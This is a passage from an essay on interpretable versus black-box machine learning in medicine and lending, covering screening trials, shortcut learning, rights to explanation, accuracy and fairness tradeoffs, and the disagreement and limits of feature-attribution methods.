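A recent trial of breast cancer screening shows how a health service can judge software by its results. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, software sorted the mammograms by risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

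The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. This is a demanding test because software could find more cancers at screening just by picking up harmless tumours, which wouldn't reduce the number of interval cancers. The results below combine figures from the paper with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

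| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers without causing more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, and AI narrowly met that standard. The trial did not establish ecancer's claim that AI-supported screening reduces these diagnoses by 12 percent.

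Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of women with cancer. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the gap may be due to chance. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women may have had tumours that would never have harmed them. Only longer follow-up can show how many women were in each position.

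None of these findings required knowing how the software reads an image. A health service with similar equipment and staff now has good evidence that it can use the software without a large rise in missed cancers. It could also save its radiologists a lot of time, since an interim analysis found that radiologists using the software had 44 percent less reading to do. Choosing between these two ways of screening is a selection decision, and it is hard to see what a readable model would add to the evidence for it.

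The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers didn't record the women's ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the software worked equally well for different groups. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test the software working alone. The results also don't show whether the sorting or the highlighting helped more. A woman whose cancer the software rated as low-risk can't learn from the trial why it did so.

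### What a test can miss

A model can do well in one hospital for reasons that don't hold in another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

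The two training hospitals had very different patients. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH's, so a model could do well just by telling the hospitals apart. About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the rule orders them correctly in 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73 percent, of cases. In about 25 percent they come from the same hospital, and these ties count half:

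AUC ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this rule, which ignores the patients' lungs entirely.

A second network, which they trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from these two places. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient when they take the picture. Zech and colleagues didn't show that the pneumonia network used the token, but they did show that such networks exploit differences between hospitals. They built new training sets that varied only in how common pneumonia was at each one:

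| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network that looked much better in the first test was worse in the second.

London could count this as support, because testing in a third place revealed the problem and he asks for tests in several places. Another example in the same paper is harder for him to answer. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube doctors inserted to treat it, so a network may learn to look for the tube. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the network could pass a test on past X-rays from any number of hospitals. It might then miss a patient who arrives at an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube. A trial on new patients could reveal this, but only after the network had missed some of them. A developer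 who learned that the network relied on the tube could reject it before anyone was at risk.

This reply supports using interpretability to select models, because the person who needs to know about the tube is deciding whether to use the model. It doesn't show that the model has to be readable, since heat maps were enough to reveal the metal token.

Cinà and colleagues also want developers to use explanations to discard medically implausible models before a trial. They think London's side offers a false choice, since developers should test a model thoroughly whether or not they can explain it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those doctors normally treat. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because the operator has to know how it can go wrong.

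The history of mistaken theories that London describes is a reason to be careful with this kind of screening. A developer can safely reject a model that relies on chest tubes, because anyone can see why it would fail. But rejecting a model because nobody can explain the pattern it uses may be the same mistake as refusing to prescribe lithium until someone could explain how it works.

### What a refused applicant is owed

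Test results describe groups of people, but someone who wants to challenge a decision needs information about her own case. Suppose a bank's tests show that 300 of every 1,000 applicants it refuses would have repaid. The bank might reasonably decide that this is the best it can do. But a refused applicant who would have repaid can't use the figure to show that, or to find out whether the bank relied on a mistake in her record.

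Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and contesting mistakes or unfair treatment. The interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. She describes a system Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to help decide which schoolteachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Even if its ratings were accurate on average, a teacher with a wrong rating couldn't show that it was wrong, and her colleagues didn't know what to do differently.

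For Vredenburgh, a right has to protect an important interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not impose too great a burden. Critics dispute whether a right to explanation meets these conditions. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. A bank could, for instance, let applicants correct their records and request a human review. But Blattner and colleagues' lending model used 518 inputs, and an applicant can't tell which errors are worth disputing unless she knows which inputs counted against her.

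Vredenburgh's argument mainly supports the aim of understanding a model, since it concerns what an institution owes people after it has chosen one. She wants institutions to explain the rules they apply and the reasons for them, and to give causal explanations of how decisions come out across the population, with experts available to help people free of charge. She doesn't ask for an account of every calculation, so a bank might be able to meet these demands with a model that nobody can read. If it couldn't, the applicant's right to an explanation would also limit which models the bank could use.

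## Does limiting the class of models cost accuracy or fairness?

A ban on black boxes, a targeted explanation and a right to an explanation can each leave a bank or hospital with fewer models to choose from. Many people assume this makes predictions less accurate. Others expect it to make decisions fairer, because outsiders can check a simple model for bias. Whether either group is right depends on the amount and kind of data and on which models the limit rules out.

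### Two sources of error

Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as a limit on the model class, which is a set of models of the same form, such as all decision trees with at most five leaves. They split a trained model's error into two parts:

error of the trained model = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, the one a developer would pick with unlimited data. Some of it may be unavoidable, since borrowers with identical records can behave differently. Estimation error is the extra error from limited data, which leads the developer to pick a model that partly fits chance patterns in the training records.

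A limit can never reduce approximation error, because every model in the smaller class was already in the larger one. But it often reduces estimation error, since a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit accidents. In this invented example, a bank either considers every kind of model or considers only scorecards:

| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data, all models | 10% | 6% | 16% |
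| Little data, scorecards only | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Much data, all models | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Much data, scorecards only | 12% | 0.3% | 12.3% |

With little data, the limit prevents two mistakes per 100 applicants. With much data, it causes 1.3 extra mistakes per 100.

The usual mathematical bounds on estimation error shrink with the square root of the number of training records. If the actual errors shrink at the same rate, the bank needs 36 times as much data to get from the top half of the table to the bottom half. At four times the original amount, both classes have a total error of 13 percent. So a regulator who finds that a scorecard is as accurate as a black box today can't assume that it still will be once the bank has more records.

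A limit can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example that might apply to lending. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three short lists. Such a rule is easy to read. But even if a rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no fast algorithm can always find one unless RP = NP, an open question closely related to P versus NP. A developer can quickly find a rule that fits just as well by allowing a longer form, which combines one condition from each list in every possible way. Three lists of five conditions then become 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 requirements. The longer rule is just as accurate on the training data, but hardly anyone could follow it.

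### Requirements on explanations also limit the class

A regulator that allows any model with a good explanation still limits which models may be used. If every model must have a scorecard that agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100, the rule forbids any model that no scorecard can imitate that closely. The 400-tree model in the invented lending example would barely qualify.

Dziugaite and colleagues describe a similar rule for images. People look at the regions of each picture that most affected a neural network's output, and they allow the network only if those regions seem sensible. The networks that pass would be hard to define with a formula, but they still form a smaller class, so the same analysis of error applies.

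Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out the statistics for requirements of this kind. Someone first specifies what the explanations should look like, for example that a skin-cancer classifier should give no weight to irrelevant patches in a photograph. The developer checks the explanations on a sample of cases and, among the models that pass, picks the one with the fewest training errors. With high probability, its error is at most

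(error of the best model that meets a slightly stricter requirement) + 2 × (complexity of the class that meets a slightly looser one) + (a term that shrinks as the training data grow)

Complexity measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels. The requirement helps if it removes models that fit chance patterns in the data and keeps at least one accurate model, but if it is too strict, it may remove every accurate model. There are "stricter" and "looser" versions of the requirement because the developer checks only some of the explanations, so a model can pass and still break the requirement on other cases. Checking more cases brings the two versions closer together.

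The aims of understanding and selection therefore overlap. A bank that explains a refusal to an applicant has only described its model. But if a regulator can reject the model because of a bad explanation, requiring explanations also limits which models may be used, and this may reduce accuracy even though no rule mentions the model's form. People who want to keep black boxes can't avoid this risk just by asking for explanations instead of readable models.

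### When a simple and accurate model is likely to exist

The cost of a limit depends partly on whether the smaller class contains an accurate model, which developers rarely know in advance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a reason to expect that it often does. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class that predict about as well as the best one:

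Rashomon set = all f in the class with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

The Rashomon set contains every model f for which L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ, where L(f) is the model's average error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is how much extra error the developer will tolerate. If the best model gets 20 percent of cases wrong and θ is 1 percentage point, the set includes every model that gets at most 21 percent wrong. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film Rashomon, in which four people describe the same crime differently.

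When good models are common, even a small class probably contains one. Suppose 1 percent of the models in a class of 100,000 are good enough. Semenova and colleagues show that a simpler class of 526 models drawn at random is then enough for their guarantee of accuracy to hold with at least 99 percent probability. The chance that all 526 draws miss the good models is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the models are good, the simpler class must contain 5,156 models.

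The argument's weak point is its assumption that simple models are drawn at random. Nobody chooses them that way, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. If default depended on a complicated combination of ten inputs, there could be thousands of accurate complex models and no accurate scorecard. Another of their results doesn't rely on random draws. It shows that a large Rashomon set contains several simple models if every good complex model has a simple model close to it and a small change to a model has only a small effect on its errors. But they admit that most of the conditions behind their results are hard to check in practice.

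As an easier check, they suggest running several standard methods on the same data. If all of them do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. In their experiments, they found accurate simple models when the Rashomon set was large. They also gradually allowed more complicated models on 52 public datasets. On all 52, the best model's training error fell at first, but past a certain point extra complexity barely reduced it, while the share of good models in the class shrank.

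This supports Rudin's view that a regulator should make companies look for a readable model before they use a black box, but it doesn't show that they will find one.

### Measured costs in credit and medicine

One comparison of credit models estimated the cost in money, using a trade credit insurer's data on more than 50,000 credit exposures to European companies. The researchers trained the models mainly on records from 2019 and tested them on the next three years. They dropped three models that couldn't produce the seven risk grades the European Central Bank requires. For each remaining model, they simulated lending €100 to every company it rated safe enough.

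The best black box, a neural network, earned about 15 to 20 basis points a year more than the best readable model, an additive model. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on €100 million of loans the difference would be €150,000 to €200,000 a year. Logistic regression earned about 25 to 30 basis points less than the neural network. The researchers also made the additive models follow expert judgment about whether each of ten inputs should raise or lower the risk, which did not make the models perform worse.

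The results are less clear than the headline figure suggests. The neural network earned the most but had one of the lowest AUCs. Boosted trees had the highest AUC, just ahead of an additive model, but earned no more than the additive models. Each model's risk estimates also determined the interest rates, up to a cap, so higher earnings could come from higher rates as well as from lending to safer companies. The researchers picked the winner in each group after seeing the results, so some of the gap may be luck.

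Other credit results suggest that limiting the class of models reduces accuracy only slightly. The readable model in the FICO challenge matched boosted trees, and in the lending study by Blattner and colleagues, a linear model with all the inputs came close to boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews the credit literature and concludes that new readable methods often lose little or no accuracy.

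The medical results described earlier roughly fit the analysis of error. Boosted trees clearly beat a simpler model only in the anesthesia project's predictions during surgery, where the team had by far the most data. The amount of data may not be the only reason, since predicting the next five minutes is a different task from predicting a whole operation, and a plain linear model is a weaker baseline than an additive model with curves.

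### Pretrained models for tables

Most of this evidence compares readable models with boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, which are no longer the most accurate methods for data in tables. Many of the best are now pretrained models, which are neural networks that a developer has already trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A bank, for example, can give such a network its records of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's record. The network then predicts the applicant's outcome without further training.

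The change was quick. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with tables, ranked the boosted-tree program LightGBM above the pretrained models TabPFNv2 and TabICL. By October 2026 the newer pretrained models were well ahead. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of them, gives ratings on TabArena's 51 datasets and on BeyondArena, a collection of 142:

| Model | Type | TabArena rating | BeyondArena rating |
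|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| TabAbax | Pretrained | 1,676 | 1,238 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Pretrained | 1,577 | 1,176 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

These are Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should win about 91 percent of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). By the same formula, TabFM should beat LightGBM about 89 percent of the time on TabArena but only about 67 percent of the time on BeyondArena. Its advantage therefore depends a lot on the choice of datasets.

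Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, and many of those wins could be small. On 49 classification datasets, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for the pretrained model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, where 1 is perfect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.047.

Pretrained models do well in lending too. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and the newest pretrained models had the best average results. Their advantage was largest when there were few records or very few defaults. This weakens the argument that limiting the class of models helps when data are scarce. A scorecard has low estimation error because it can't represent complicated patterns. Although a pretrained model can represent them, it has already learned from other tables which ones are plausible,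 so it may need fewer of the bank's own records to find the right ones.

Pretrained models therefore make Rudin's ban harder to trigger, because a scorecard that matches boosted trees might still perform worse than a pretrained model. However, the ratings in the table compare black boxes with each other, so they don't show how far behind a good scorecard or additive model would be. *TabAbax* also warns that its model may be worse on noisy data with weak patterns, because its developers filtered out artificial tables whose outcomes were hard to predict. Loan default is one of the noisy problems on which Rudin expects small models to match black boxes.

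They are also unusually hard to understand. TabAbax has about 29 million parameters, and each prediction also depends on the past records the bank supplies. If some of those records are wrong, the predictions can get worse without anyone noticing. The heart-rate error in the pneumonia records, by contrast, showed up in the additive model's graphs.

But a pretrained model could help a regulator who prefers scorecards. Since it needs no tuning, anyone with the bank's data could run it and find out roughly how much less accurate the scorecard is. That would make Rudin's weaker proposal, the reporting rule, easier to enforce.

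### Images and text

Limiting the class of models was found to lose little accuracy in lending and medicine, but the loss is larger for images and text. Baesens and colleagues call deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, the "uncontested state-of-the-art" for both.

Each column in a table has a fixed meaning, but the same tumour can appear in different places on different scans. A decision tree that checked five pixels would therefore have a very high approximation error, and more data wouldn't reduce it. A rule that allows only small trees might barely reduce the accuracy of a bank's models for tabular data but make a hospital's image software useless.

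Some systems combine the two kinds of data. A lender could use a neural network to turn the text of a business plan into a number and use that number in a scorecard. Baesens and colleagues cite an earlier argument that deep learning is most useful in credit for extracting information from sources like text. The scorecard's points would still be easy to read, but it would be hard to explain why one business plan got a 7 and another a 4. A regulator would have to decide whether a model is still interpretable when one of its inputs comes from a black box.

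### Less discriminatory models of equal accuracy

Models that are about equally accurate may still treat groups of people very differently. Suppose a bank's scorecard has an AUC of 0.78 and approves 70 percent of majority applicants and 60 percent of minority applicants. Another scorecard, which replaces length of credit history with a record of rent payments, also has an AUC of 0.78 but approves 69 and 65 percent. The bank can't defend the first scorecard on grounds of accuracy. Lawyers call the second one a less discriminatory alternative.

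A regulator could ask the bank to look for such models systematically, by solving

minimise (approval gap of f) subject to L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

This is a search through the Rashomon set for the model with the smallest gap. The regulator has to choose θ, which sets how much accuracy the bank must be willing to give up. The bank should also test the selected model on new applicants, because if it tries thousands of models, one may have a small gap in the original data by luck.

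A regulator who allows only short scorecards may rule out the least discriminatory model. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) compares scorecards with decision diagrams, a more complex kind of branching model in which each step can combine several inputs. The decision diagrams included some models that favoured women and others that favoured men, all with nearly the same accuracy. The scorecards offered a narrower range, and limiting the size of the models narrowed it further.

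The conflict isn't always serious. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) experimented with decision trees trained to meet fairness requirements and found that keeping the trees shallow often worsened the results only slightly. The results also depended on which method the developers used to make the models fair. Some of these methods change the inputs to remove correlations with a protected trait. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) point out that the altered inputs may no longer mean anything to a reader.

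### Can simplicity itself be unfair?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group.

In their model, an institution ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. It wants the people it accepts to be well qualified and more of them to come from the disadvantaged group. A rule is simple if it sorts applicants into cells using only some of their characteristics, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Small decision trees work this way, as do rules that use only a few of the available inputs.

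The theorem assumes that group membership makes no difference to people who are otherwise the same. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group makes up a smaller share of people at each higher level of qualification. Finally, it assumes that no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average by coincidence.

Here is an invented example. A lender has 1,000 applicants, half from each group:

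| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and savings | 90% | 300 | 100 |
| Steady income only | 70% | 100 | 100 |
| Savings only | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| Neither | 40% | 40 | 200 |

The lender can make 300 loans. Its simple rule looks only at income, so it picks 300 people at random from the 600 with a steady income. The results of this rule and some alternatives are:

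| Rule | Loans repaid | Loans to disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 250 | 100 |
| Income only, but disadvantaged applicants who also have savings come first | 254 | 140 |
| Income and savings | 270 | 75 |
| Income and group | 255 | 0 |

The second rule is better than the first in both respects. It moves the 100 disadvantaged applicants with both income and savings out of a cell where their savings didn't count, and accepts them before everyone else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some improvement of this kind is always possible. Sometimes it involves moving less qualified members of the advantaged group down the ranking.

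The last row illustrates their other main result. Among applicants with a steady income, 85 percent of the advantaged group and 80 percent of the disadvantaged group would repay. The difference arises only because more of the advantaged group have savings. A lender that looked at savings would gain nothing by also looking at group membership, but a lender that ignores savings has a reason to use group membership as a substitute, and then the disadvantaged group gets no loans.

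Something like this may have happened in hiring. Some US states and cities stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help people with convictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records.

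### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't show that a bank would become fairer by replacing a simple model with an ordinary black box. In the example, using all the information about income and savings increased repayments but reduced loans to the disadvantaged group from 100 to 75. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same kind of loss at some acceptance rates in an example of their own. The rule that improved both results had to treat applicants differently according to their group. US lenders can't legally do this with race, though a college might do it for applicants from poor areas. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge the legal problem but argue that people need to know what is lost because of such prohibitions.

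The size of the improvement is also unknown and could be tiny. The complex rule has to be strictly better only for at least one number of accepted applicants.

The results also depend on the assumption about disadvantage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that it isn't enough for one group to be less qualified on average. In their example, the average qualification is 0.182 in one group and 0.174 in the other, but the lower-scoring group has more of the very best applicants. Some simple rules can't be improved there, and using group membership helps the group with the lower average.

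Evidence from real data is mixed. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments that measured simplicity by the number of inputs. The effect on fairness followed no general pattern and depended on how the protected trait, the other inputs and the outcome were correlated.

The theorem also applies only to rules that put distinguishable people in the same cell, and not every model that people call interpretable does this. An additive model that uses all 46 facts about a pneumonia patient doesn't have to, because a change in any one of them can change the score. Even boosted trees and neural networks can't use information that nobody collected. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning against leaving out inputs that let disadvantaged applicants show they are well qualified. A regulator who wants readable models could allow scorecards with more characteristics, though each extra one makes the scorecard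 take longer to read.

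## Are explanations faithful, and do they stay so once approval depends on them?

A rule that limits banks to readable models can make their predictions somewhat less accurate. A bank that instead keeps a black box and explains it risks giving wrong explanations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. This is hard to check, because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. Explanation methods are easy to compare with each other, though, and they often explain the same prediction differently.

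### When explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

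The data scientists rarely compared the raw numbers, since each method has its own scale. They looked at which inputs came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same estimate of default risk (the example is invented):

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card balances, raises risk | Card balances, raises risk |
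| 2 | Late payments, raises risk | Late payments, lowers risk |
| 3 | Credit history, raises risk | Income, lowers risk |
| 4 | Income, lowers risk | Credit history, raises risk |

Both methods list the same four inputs, so feature agreement is 1. Three inputs have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.75. Two have the same rank, so rank agreement is 0.5. Only card balances match on both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare the overall order of the inputs. The methods put five of the six pairs in the same order, so pairwise agreement is 0.83. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.8.

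Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four methods that use gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes as its inputs change slightly. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German loan applications, which had 20 inputs instead of seven, and most on news articles, where rank agreement was usually below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

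Some of the higher figures mean little. Feature agreement on the COMPAS data compared the top five inputs out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three inputs, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and lists drawn at random would average 0.71.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP 67 percent of the time it was an option, and one of the gradient methods 7 percent. In about a third of cases they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find mistakes. A doctor who did this with the pneumonia model might have rejected the explanation that revealed the asthma pattern.

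Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two tried to measure faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent had no principled method, which is 12 of these 14 people.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the methods people compare measure different quantities. Suppose a score is 3a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient method gives a weight of 3 to a and 1 to b, so it ranks a first. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 3 and 10, so it ranks b first. Both are correct, because a matters more per unit and b contributes more to this applicant's score.

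This probably explains much of what Krishna and colleagues found. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points. Gradients multiplied by inputs agreed with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the path from a baseline case to the applicant, but this pair disagreed with the first. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, the two methods in each pair give identical results. *GRANITE* (2026) traces other disagreements to correlated inputs and to inputs whose effects depend on each other, and divides the population into groups within which the methods mostly agree.

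A bank could therefore settle some disagreements by stating exactly what its method measures. But the applicant may have wanted to know something else.

### Why a credit can't show what to change

As an earlier example showed, an applicant can't always tell from a correct Shapley value whether changing an input would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the credits it gives to the inputs add up to the total. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function.

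The proof is easiest to follow when the score depends only on income. Income then gets all the credit, which equals an applicant's score minus the average score. The applicant wants to know what happens at incomes near her own, but the average depends mostly on people whose incomes are far from hers. Someone could give income's credit any value by changing the model only at those incomes.

In this invented example, she earns €50,000 and scores 60. A fifth of applicants earn between €45,000 and €55,000, with incomes spread evenly across that range, and their average score is also 60.

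| Model | Effect of €1,000 more near her income | Average score of everyone else | Average score overall | Her credit for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 47.5 | 50 | +10 |
| B | −1 | 47.5 | 50 | +10 |
| C | +1 | 72.5 | 70 | −10 |

Models A and B give her the same credit, although a raise would help her under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C give her opposite credits, although they treat everyone near her identically.

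Any rule she uses to interpret credits must treat A and B the same way. If she always takes +10 to mean that a raise would help, she is right about A and wrong about B. If she concludes this 70 percent of the time, she is right 70 percent of the time about A and 30 percent about B. Her two success rates can't add up to more than 100 percent, and she could do equally well by guessing without an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models with any number of inputs and for any two ways a model might behave near the applicant. The proof only requires that the class of models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent.

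This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem is common. They first considered very simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, and proved that under certain conditions the credit has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. For a sample of cases, they changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on data in tables, perhaps because networks trained on such data can be quite simple, but no method did well on images. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, so they are only indirect evidence about many credit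 models.

If the model is linear, all these methods still correctly describe what a change would do. If the change is tiny, the gradient is enough. For larger changes, people can run the model on altered inputs and look at the result. The bank in the invented lending example did this when it tried card balances at 40 percent, so the theorem doesn't affect what it told the applicant.

Running the model is cheap for one input and expensive for many. Suppose the output can't change by more than 1 percentage point when an input moves by 1 percent of its range. An examiner wants to know whether moving the input by up to 5 percent could change the output by at least 1 point. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random tries would detect this with a probability of at least

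1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five tries give 92 percent. For ten inputs that change together, the examiner would need about 20,000 tries to get above 90 percent.

### Explanations that come with guarantees

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the result to more kinds of explanation. They imagine someone who knows roughly what kind of model the bank uses, for example that it is a decision tree. The bank's prediction for her rules out some trees, and an explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues count the explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases.

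If a decision tree can be any size, a SHAP explanation of one decision implies nothing about the next, because a huge tree can treat almost every applicant separately. The same explanations become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would reverse the decision, are likewise uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change.

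This brings the aims of understanding and selection closer together. Defenders of post-hoc explanations usually say that they work for any model. According to Günther and colleagues, an applicant can draw conclusions from one only if she knows that the model is fairly simple, and a rule about which models banks may use could give her that assurance. A regulator who limited the depth of trees would make explanations of them more useful, even if the trees were still too large to read. But an explanation can be informative in this sense and still tell her very little.

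Another solution is to attach the guarantee to the explanation, as most of the same team propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). They describe an applicant who is told that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her chances. Either assumption could be false for a complicated model.

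An explanation card states which of these assumptions are safe. The researchers made one for a decision tree trained on old German loan records. The card advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks and adds that saving more is fine. The advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account, and it may fail if she changes jobs. The card is much more useful than the advice alone, but its usefulness depends on the model behaving consistently across a wide range of cases. With an erratic model, the card would be mostly warnings, though the applicant would at least know not to rely on the advice.

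When two inputs carry nearly the same information, retraining can move credit from one to the other, so no card can make a ranking of them stable. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of all the inputs can't be both faithful and stable. One way out is to leave such inputs unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes giving credit to groups of inputs rather than single ones.

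Explanations also depend on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that explanations of how much each input contributed could differ greatly even when the models made the same predictions. The explanations were mostly similar for models of the same type, but much less so for models of different types, such as trees and linear models. A bank's choice between two equally accurate models can therefore change the reasons it gives applicants.

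### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

A developer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get, but a bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer an explanation the applicant can't use to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations can't be trusted in the bank's case, because there are so many legitimate ways to explain a decision that the bank can pick a convenient one without lying.

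A lender's choice of method can affect which explanation an applicant receives. On German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of an invented 25-year-old who earns €25,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would qualify if she earned €40,000 more and were ten years older. It could also truthfully tell her that she would qualify at 70 on her present income, which gives her nothing to act on.

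The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94 percent of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for those patients.

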